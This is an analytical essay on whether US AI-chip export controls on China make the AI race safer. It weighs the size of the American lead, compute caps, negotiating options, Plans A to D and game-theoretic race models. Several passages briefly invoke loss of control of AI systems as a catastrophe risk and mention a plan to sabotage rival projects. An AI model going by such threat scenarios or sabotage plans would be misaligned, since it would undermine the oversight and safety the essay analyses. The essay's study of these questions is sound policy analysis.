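Some safety cooperation needs much less trust than a treaty does. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. The United States could do that while refusing to sell China Blackwell chips. Premise 5 is therefore more convincing for agreements that need inspection than for shared research.

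Triolo also fears war. He argues that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group, a research consultancy, likewise expects a "cornered" China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. But in Triolo's example, American progress is the cause of Beijing's alarm, so selling China some H200s would reduce it only if the chips kept Chinese developers reasonably close to American ones.

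### Two objections that are not about safety

Critics often mix the safety objection with two others. One is that the controls don't work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is widespread, that developers now gain a great deal from better algorithms, and that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. It recommends that the United States and its partners add to the controls rather than drop them, including with limits on computing power and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud. Someone who accepted premises 1 and 2 would expect these additions to make relations worse.

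The other objection is that the controls make American firms lose sales and market leadership. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that scarcity will make China invest more in its own chips, and that Huawei could then use the many phones and other devices it has abroad to win customers for its data-centre chips. It recommends selling China capable chips, though not the best. Its aim is to keep America ahead in AI, a goal that people worried about racing may not share.

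Triolo makes all three objections. The first harm he lists is the losses of Nvidia, ASML and other chip companies, which he puts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and the third is to safety. Readers can accept the commercial complaint without accepting the rest.

Liu reports that a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted tighter controls, as has Nvidia, which has sales to protect. On the other side, her article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, which the article criticises. Ding, whose newsletter depends on subscribers, complains that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic now work there or hope to.

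### Can controls that fail leave China desperate?

The objection that controls don't work is hard to reconcile with the objection that they make the race more dangerous. If Chinese developers can get the compute they need through smuggling, rented chips and better algorithms, a shortage can't be driving them to cut corners or Beijing to threaten Taiwan. If the shortage is severe enough to do that, the controls are working. Chinese commentators face the same problem. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, scholars describe the November rule as technological containment but also say it won't curb China's steady development in AI.

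Part of the conflict disappears if we separate hostility from scarcity. An attempt to hold a country back can anger its government even if the attempt fails, so premises 1 and 5 don't require the controls to work. Timing also reduces the conflict. Triolo expects the controls to make large amounts of compute hard to get at first, but he expects this pressure to ease as Chinese factories produce more. China could then be short of chips in the years when the race is most tense and independent of American suppliers afterwards.

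I think the best reconciliation is that the controls partly work. Chinese developers pay more for chips, use weaker ones and lose some months, which is enough to cause resentment and haste. But they make up much of the loss through efficiency and distillation, so they stay close behind. The United States would then face a resentful rival, and its lead would be too short to give it time for safety work.

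This version is coherent, but Anthropic's remedy of closing the loopholes to lengthen the lead could answer it. Critics must then show either that China would be more dangerous far behind than close behind, or that the loopholes can't be closed. Chatham House expects developers to get around any single point of control, which supports the second claim. If it is right, tighter chip controls would add to the resentment without changing the lead much.

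## Views that depend on timing and on what is offered in return

The arguments for and against the controls could each be right in different circumstances. Some writers therefore support the controls only under certain conditions, which usually concern how soon very powerful AI arrives or whether Beijing would agree to slow down.

### How soon powerful AI arrives

The effect of chip export controls depends on how soon AI can transform economies and armies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* calls this the fundamental debate. If such AI is two or three years away, Chinese factories have little time to replace the chips the US withholds, and the controls could keep China from using advanced AI on a large scale. If it is a decade or more away, China will probably make its own chips before they matter most, and American firms will have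 lost the revenue. China would also depend less on Taiwan's factories, so Beijing might see less to lose from a war over the island.

Jeffrey Ding draws the same distinction in ChinAI. He argues that over a decade the benefits of the controls shrink, while China builds an independent chip industry and suppliers reorganize so that future controls can't reach them. He expects the long timetable because more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also mocks Dario Amodei for moving his forecast from 2026–27 to 2028, but a delay of about a year is weak evidence that the wait will last another decade.

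Ding's history is more relevant to the military case for the controls than to the safety case, because it concerns how long economies and armies take to make use of a technology. A developer could lose control of an AI system inside its own data centre before any army had adopted it, so someone could accept Ding's account of electricity and still think the next two years will be decisive for safety.

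Suppose, for illustration, that China would be able to make all the AI chips it needs by 2036 if it could keep buying American ones, but by 2033 if export controls cut off that supply.

| Powerful AI arrives in | China's supply under denial | China's supply if sales continue |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Short of chips | Ample, but dependent on American chips |
| 2034 | Self-sufficient | Ample, but dependent on American chips |
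| 2039 | Self-sufficient | Self-sufficient |

If powerful AI arrives in 2029, denying China chips works, and it doesn't matter that denial brings Chinese self-sufficiency forward. If it arrives in 2039, denial makes little difference to how much compute China has by then, and the United States has lost sales and trust. Denial turns out worst if powerful AI arrives between those dates, in 2034, because Washington would have lost the power to cut China off when it most wanted to use it.

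The example also treats withholding chips and withholding chipmaking machines as a single policy. Withholding the machines should delay Chinese self-sufficiency, so someone who expects a long wait has a reason to sell China the chips but not the machines.

The International Center for Law & Economics recommends flexible controls that can change as the technology does. That is sensible, but later changes can't reverse every effect of earlier policy. Chips already sold keep working for years, and a Chinese chip industry would not disappear if Washington allowed sales again.

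People who hold this view would lean more towards denying China chips if they saw strong evidence that AI was close to automating its own development. They would lean more towards the critics if they saw evidence that progress was stalling or that Chinese factories were catching up sooner than expected. Even if AI were about to automate its own development, that wouldn't fully resolve the critics' concerns, since Beijing can resent the controls and hurry long before it has chips of its own.

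### Capping China's total compute

The Trump administration has tried to sell China chips that are some way behind the best. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, object that enough older chips can make up for their age. Many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use the older H200. Both writers work at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Phillips-Robins advised Biden's commerce secretary on export controls. They take the administration's wish to export as given and propose limiting China's total compute.

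They calculate a country's total by counting its AI chips and weighting each by how much work it can do. They estimate the current American advantage at roughly 10 to 1, with a likely range from 9 to 1 to 12 to 1, and suggest letting it fall to perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. If the United States has 100 units, China has 10 at the current ratio and could have 12.5 at 8 to 1, an increase of a quarter.

That room would grow as American companies built more data centres. But Chinese-made and smuggled chips would take up some of it, just as licensed imports would, so the better Huawei did, the fewer chips Nvidia could sell to China.

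The January 2026 rule is much looser, capping sales to China at half the American volume. Phillips-Robins and Tan say it could allow as many as 2 million H200s. If Washington applied the same rule to every chip and American companies bought another 100 units, China could buy 50. The totals would then be 200 for the United States and 60 for China, reducing the American advantage to about 3.3 to 1.

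Phillips-Robins and Tan would also limit exports to chips no better than those Chinese companies can already make in commercial quantities. The H200 would have failed this test when they wrote, because it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, which they call China's best chip. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants a stricter ratio, with exports allowed only while American data centres have at least ten times China's compute.

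The main difficulty is measuring the ratio. If it is 12 to 1, China has 8.3 units and could add 4.2 before reaching 8 to 1. If it is 9 to 1, China could add only 1.4, a third as many. Both estimates fall within the paper's range. The inputs are just as uncertain. The administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Officials would also have to decide how to count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

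Phillips-Robins and Tan want to balance national security against market share, and they don't claim that their ratio would make AI safer. It would also do little to reassure Beijing, since its stated purpose would be to hold China to about an eighth of American compute. People who favour a cap should move to full denial if a small change in the ratio turns out to shorten American developers' lead by months. If Chinese developers stay about six months behind whatever the ratio, the cap protects very little and the critics have the better case.

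### Negotiating first

Another view is that Washington should have proposed international rules for AI before restricting anything, and withheld chips only if Beijing refused the rules. The controls would then have worked like the sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, which respond to a particular act, and Beijing would have known what it had to do to get the chips.

Since the controls already exist, the nearest policy available now is to offer to relax them in exchange for an agreement. But Beijing would have to want what was offered. When Trump approved H200 sales, he asked for a share of the proceeds and nothing on AI safety, and Beijing then held back imports. Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines would make a more attractive offer, but the United States would lose more if the agreement collapsed. Beijing might also doubt that the offer would last, because Washington has repeatedly changed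 the rules over four years.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh explains why the controls could help or hurt such a negotiation. They worsen China's prospects without a deal, which gives Beijing a reason to want one, but they improve America's, which gives Washington less reason to want one. The controls may therefore make a deal more likely if Beijing is the reluctant side and less likely if Washington is. Marsh leaves export controls out of his main recommendations because he doesn't know whether they are good or bad, and he reports that opinions within the AI Futures Project vary.

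In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that China could plausibly accept a deal because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Under this deal, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, then move them to data centres that each side could audit. The plan's designers estimate that 98.5% of existing chips could be found. If Alexander is right about China's motive, controls that put it further behind would make a tie more attractive to Beijing but harder to sell in Washington, which would have more to give up.

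People who want to negotiate first say they would support denying China chips if it refused a serious offer. They would side with critics of the controls if Beijing showed it would accept inspections, but not while the controls lasted.

### Plans A to D

How much the controls matter also depends on what happens if there is no agreement. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and the AI Futures Project distinguish several possible plans by letter. Marsh defines them as follows:

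- Plan A is an international agreement to slow down, with ways for each side to check that the other is complying.
- Plan B has no strong agreement. The US government builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on alignment research done largely by AI. It also sabotages projects that won't cooperate, including Chinese ones.
- Plan C leaves the race to companies. The leaders worry somewhat about alignment and hope to gain enough of a lead to work on it later.
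- Plan D is also a race between companies, but the leading one is not concerned about alignment and only a handful of its employees work on the problem.

The plan letters have since changed slightly. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a 2026 scenario Greenblatt wrote with the AI Futures Project calls Plan B "Fight China" and Plan C "Burn the Lead", and adds Plan S, a complete shutdown.

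Chip denial is most useful in Plan B, which can't work without a lead. In Plan D it does almost nothing for safety, because nobody in charge would use the lead to improve it. People disagree about Plan C. Supporters of the controls think a worried company would use the extra months well. Sceptics think a company racing without government oversight will probably build something it can't control, and that the company's nationality would then hardly matter.

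In Plan A, the controls matter mainly because they affect the chance of reaching an agreement. Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest plan but also the least likely, and C or D the most likely. Greenblatt agrees that Plan A probably won't happen but thinks it is worth pushing for. The best reply to those who would negotiate first is based on Plan A being unlikely. The controls help most when no agreement can be reached, which is probably where the world is heading, and relaxing them unilaterally might do little to change that.

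This reply is strong when an agreement is unlikely, and it weakens as an agreement becomes more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an agreement without controls is 10%, that an agreement would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, and that controls would reduce it by 2 points if there is no agreement. Keeping the controls is then better unless they lower the chance of an agreement from 10% to under 4%. But if the chance starts at 50%, a fall to 46% is enough to make the controls a mistake.

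### Fewer chips for everyone

Some people want to slow AI down everywhere. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter proposes heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and guesses that in many cases these alone would provide an extra 15 to 30 years. Another thinks the less compute there is in the world, the better.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) give a reason for preferring a general slowdown to an American lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI developed by anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. In their judgement, the danger of both loss of control and war is high if the US government races for dominance and low if countries agree to halt, though they admit that a halt would be difficult to implement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature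 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty for such a halt but concedes that the political will does not yet exist.

Denying chips to China is a poor substitute for such a treaty. If American buyers take the chips instead, the world has as much compute as before, and the leading developers have more of it. Controls on chipmaking machines, however, can reduce the total number of chips produced.

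In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz attacks the Trump administration for giving away America's advantage in compute. Thane Ruthenis replies in a comment with the unusual argument that policies which slow American developers and help others may be good, because the others would use the chips less well or not for human-level AI at all. He would rather have about three more years before human-level AI arrives than bet on American companies being more careful. His argument depends on his belief that Chinese developers have little wish to race. If they do race, sending chips to China may only spread the danger.

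Ruthenis takes one counterargument more seriously, which is that Western countries will find it easier to ban dangerous research later, or to negotiate a ban with China, if they keep control of the chips. He would still give up that advantage for a delay of a few years.

A delay also has to last long enough to be useful. Alexander doubts that even a treaty could delay superintelligence by more than a few decades. Arms-control agreements tend to break down, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous models on hardware that is easy to hide.

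Someone who wants AI development to slow down everywhere would have reason to support export controls if they reduced the world's total compute, or if the US government used a secure lead to restrain American companies. But if the chips withheld from China mostly go to American developers who then move faster, that person should oppose the controls, even if China doesn't react at all.

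## How large a lead the controls produce

Estimates of the compute gap depend on which chips people count. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), an inventory by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned more than 70%, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The inventory leaves out smuggled chips, and adding Epoch AI's estimate of those lowers the ratio to roughly 8 to 1. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites other Epoch AI figures that imply a ratio of about 5 to 1.

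Ten to one is a reasonable middle figure. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, though one might expect a ratio that large to produce a lead of years.

### Why a tenfold gap gives a lead of months

A single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, Chinese production and rented capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents (one is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100). His colleague Nick Corvino estimated how much compute Chinese developers need to train and run their models, and got about 2.8 million, though he cautioned that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A developer that put 100,000 H100-equivalents into one run would use less than 4% of either total.

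American developers don't put most of their compute into one run either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites an estimate that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, took 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and should take about 7% by late 2026. Much of the rest now goes to post-training, which refines how the model performs particular tasks.

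Even when the leader's training runs are much larger, they put it only months ahead, because runs keep growing. If both sides' runs grow by a factor of *g* each year, and the follower's are smaller by a factor of *R*, the follower reaches the leader's present scale after log *R* / log *g* years. With an illustrative *g* of 5, a tenfold difference gives a lag of 17 months. If the follower pools its chips so that its largest run is a third the size of the leader's, the lag falls to 8 months. If it also gets twice as much out of each chip, through distillation and methods the leader has already proven, the lag falls to 3 months.

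Jensen Huang argues that China already has enough compute for frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that he asked why Chinese companies couldn't simply use four or ten times as many weaker chips. One difficulty is that different developers own the chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that China's compute tends to have many defects, and concludes that large training runs are much harder there, though not impossible.

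### Where the gap matters more

Developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Qian reports that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder for those companies to recruit Chinese researchers working in the United States. The compute gap may therefore explain part of the apparent talent gap.

A chip shortage also limits how many people can use a model. A company trains a model once, but every answer uses more chip time. A developer that runs short has to turn customers away, raise prices or offer a smaller model, so it earns less money to develop its next model.

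The gap in chips could matter most for AI research done by AI. A side with ten times the chips can run roughly ten times as many copies of a model working as a researcher. The formula above assumes that leader and follower improve at the same rate, but if the side with more chips also improves faster, its lead keeps growing. Anthropic expects this to happen. If it does, the small leads of the past few years are a poor guide to the next few years.

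### How far behind Chinese models are

Three organisations have published useful measurements. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI has since published its own figure for hacking in *Open-weight models*.

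| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Three of the four estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. The two comparisons are nearly the same for now, because the leading open-weight models in these tests are Chinese.

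The size of the measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which are secret, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI belongs to the same government department that runs the export controls, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

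CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 for ability and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a large difference in what two models can do.

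A lag in months also depends on the date it is counted from. Most of these estimates give the age of the American model that a Chinese model has just matched. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching an American model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. Epoch AI's four-month lag likewise corresponds to about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI about eight months.

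Estimates of the lead also depend on when models are released. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A model with a strong general score can also be weak at specific tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 tasks, the American models wrote complete working exploits for 20, while Kimi K3 wrote none.

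Claims of a lead of a year or more are mostly about the future. Anthropic's estimate of 12 to 24 months, for example, is for 2028 and assumes tighter controls. For models already on the market, the 2026 measurements show a lead of roughly four to eight months. The lead may be longer when unreleased models are counted, since American developers sometimes keep their best models from the public for months.

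### Ways round the controls

Smuggling has probably supplied more of China's compute than any other illegal or disputed route. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The middle estimate amounts to about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year.

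Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The first estimate starts from court cases and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each one sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

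Renting chips abroad was legal for most of this period. The Institute for Progress estimate mentioned earlier puts rented chips at 24% of China's compute. Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 Nvidia B200s from a Japanese company for $1.2 billion, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), and many such contracts run five to seven years. These chips matter beyond their number because a Chinese company can't legally import a B200, while a data centre abroad offers thousands of them in one place. The November rule could reduce this supply.

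Licensed sales have added much less. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026. At $25,000 each, the price implied by two smuggling cases in Epoch AI's data, that is just under 100,000 chips, or less than 4% of China's compute.

Distillation lets developers get more out of the chips they already have. Anthropic links nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic named, has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. An insider says that as OpenAI and Anthropic have improved their defences, Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta.

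Blocking distillation and blocking rented chips should slow different stages of model development. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that defences against distillation mostly affect post-training, which produces the smaller updates between major releases. Limits on rented chips affect the large pretraining runs behind the major releases. If the American lead grows in 2027, export controls will be only part of the reason, because the defences against distillation are the AI companies' own measures.

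### What the lead would be without the controls

The history of the lead gives little sign that the controls have had a large effect. According to Epoch AI, China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen over time, but the measured lead has not clearly grown. UK AISI found that the lead in hacking shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. Supporters of the controls can reply that China would have caught up completely without them, and these figures don't rule that out.

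Delays to model releases are more direct evidence. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Another insider said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because chips in China couldn't make up the shortfall. The Business Times, which carried the story, says Kimi K4 will likely come out in mid-2027, about half a year later than the January release that Moonshot's usual schedule implies.

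These are forecasts by anonymous people, and a company running late has a reason to blame Washington. The same insiders also blame the defences against distillation. Moonshot is also an extreme case, because it prefers to rent chips abroad, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. If one of them releases a strong model on time, the US lead over China hardly changes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, only slightly longer than the longest lag in the table.

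Another approach is to estimate how many more chips China would have without the controls. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China if no chips were exported or smuggled there. With unrestricted H200 sales, that advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The lower figure assumes very high Chinese demand, and Chinese companies might not have the money to buy that many chips. For comparison, the biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing this year, according to Carnegie Endowment researchers.

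Without controls, Chinese buyers would have bought many of the smuggled and rented chips legally. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price, so the same money would have bought up to twice as many. Since smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, the extra chips would raise its total by about a third at most. Legal buyers could also have had newer chips than the ones made for the Chinese market, which would raise the total further.

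Even without the controls, shortages of money and talent would have kept China behind for a while. Qian cites research finding that of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Qian doubts that China's large electricity supply or its data make up for this.

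Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the chip shortage probably encouraged many of the efficiency improvements in Chinese open-weight models. If so, those improvements made up for some of the chips China lost to the controls.

If China would have had between a third more compute and twice as much without controls, and training runs grow fivefold a year, the formula gives a difference of two to five months. Moonshot's expected delay suggests about six. The controls therefore plausibly account for two to six months of the lead. Their effect could be near zero only if better methods had made up for almost all the missing chips. If it were much more than six months, China would now be about level or ahead without them, despite its smaller budgets.

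The basis for this range is weak. Nobody has observed a China without controls, so the amount of extra compute it would have is a guess. The range also depends on how fast training runs grow. If they grow threefold a year, doubling China's compute is worth almost eight months, and if they grow tenfold, it is worth less than four.

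## What formal race models say about leads and corner-cutting

The controls may add two to six months to the American lead, but the race becomes safer only if the leader has a reason to spend that time on safety. Economists and philosophers have studied these incentives with game theory, which assumes that each player does what serves it best given what the others do. Their models help identify the assumptions needed to conclude that a longer lead reduces corner-cutting, but they are not evidence of how real companies behave.

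### Gap and enmity

In the simplest model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

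A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At enmity 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds safely, and at enmity 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, with a gap of 0.3 between them and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. Winning that way is worth about 0.7 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5, so the follower cuts its precautions. The leader must then cut too or lose. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.6, because the follower no longer gains by cutting further. To win, it would have to set its safety just below 0.3, which is worth about 0.3, and a win for the leader is worth the same (0.6 × 0.5).

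The same reasoning works for any numbers. To beat a leader with safety *s*, the follower must lower its own safety to just under *s* minus the gap. It gains from this only if *s* − gap is more than *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently, if *s* × *e* is more than the gap. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as gap / *e*, or 1 if that ratio is above 1, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues give this same formula.

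Chip denial could change both terms:

| | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Wider gap, same enmity | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wider gap, enmity up by a third | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Wider gap, enmity up by more | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Supporters of denial expect something like the second row, and opponents expect something like the last. The leader becomes more careful if the gap grows by a larger percentage than enmity does, and less careful if enmity grows by more. Both sides could accept the model and still disagree about denial, because they disagree about whether it increases the gap or enmity by a larger percentage.

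With percentages, the formula can also be applied to a lead in months, if the gap is proportional to the lead. Suppose the American lead is six months. If the controls account for two of those months, they have raised the lead from four months to six, and enmity would have to rise by half to cancel the benefit. If they account for four, they have tripled the lead from two months to six, and enmity would have to triple. These figures support the controls already in place. The case for tightening them further is less clear, because a seventh month would add only a sixth to the lead, and an equal percentage rise in enmity would cancel the benefit.

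Only the follower's enmity appears in this derivation. Armstrong and colleagues don't separate it from the leader's because they give every team the same enmity. If the United States leads, the relevant enmity is how much Beijing would mind an American victory, not how much Washington fears a Chinese one. This is awkward for supporters of export controls, because the controls target the country whose enmity matters and could increase it.

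The best reply to the worry about hostility is a very long lead, like the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. Enmity in the model has a maximum of 1, where the leader's safety equals the gap. So a leader with a gap of 0.6 would be at least as careful as in the first row of the table, however hostile the follower became.

How many months count as a very long lead depends on how much time safety precautions take. A gap of 1 is the lead a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them would save a developer a year, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.5. If it would save only two months, a six-month lead already allows complete safety, and a longer one adds no further safety. Someone who thinks safety work takes little time therefore has less reason to support the controls on safety grounds.

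### When teams cannot see the gap

The result that Jeffrey Ding quotes in ChinAI comes from a different version of the model, in which each team knows only its own capability. A team's safety is its capability divided by 1 + *e*(*n* − 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With enmity at 0.5, the divisor is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. At a given capability, a team below maximum safety takes fewer precautions when it faces more rivals.

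More teams also make it more likely that at least one is very capable, and a very capable team can be careful and still win. Under the formulas, if capabilities range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five. If they range from 0 to 6, it falls from about 2% to 0.5%.

Another feature of this version gives more support to Ding's doubts about a long lead. Nobody in it knows how large the gap is, so the gap isn't in the formula and a leader can't relax because of it. In practice, American developers have a fair idea of their lead because they can test the models that Chinese companies publish, but they know less about the ones not yet released.

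Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a new reason to cut corners.

### Pause or race

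In Armstrong's model, teams can make fine adjustments to their level of safety, which governments can't easily do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, which they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state runs no such risk but is less likely to win.

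What the states choose depends mainly on three quantities:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. It reflects hostility among other things, so it does much the same job as enmity.
- The cost of disaster is a multiple of the value of winning safely. It can be greater than 1, so a state can think losing control of AI far worse than losing the race.

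A fourth quantity, uncertainty about the technology, makes the better-placed state less sure of winning.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each does whichever it expects the other to do. In Subversion the leader pauses and the follower races.

When the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, the model's formulas imply that a leader with a gap of 0.2 would win 88% of the time if both states acted the same way.

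| Cost of disaster | States level | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |

The first row supports chip denial. When the states are level, they both race, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. When one is ahead, it has enough of a lead to pause. The follower still races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%.

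In the second row, a gap could do harm if the two states would have trusted each other when level. Both would then have paused and run no risk, whereas with a gap the follower races whatever the leader does. Without that trust, both would have raced, and the gap helps. The gap itself should therefore worry only those critics who think Washington and Beijing could have trusted each other. In the last row, the gap removes the need for trust, because the leader pauses whatever the follower does and the follower then prefers to pause too.

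Hostility still affects whether states can sustain a joint pause. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain one once the harm from a disaster reaches about 0.8, instead of about 1.6. If denying China chips makes each side more afraid of losing, a pause becomes harder to sustain.

The exact thresholds deserve little weight because nobody knows how to measure a real lead or catastrophe on these scales. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper's more optimistic claim, that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, rests on open letters, opinion polls and the creation of safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival.

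Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a greater fear of disaster would not slow the race. In Tan's model, both players suffer the disaster whichever of them causes it, so the harm appears on both sides of each player's decision about when to deploy and cancels out. A worse disaster only widens the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss.

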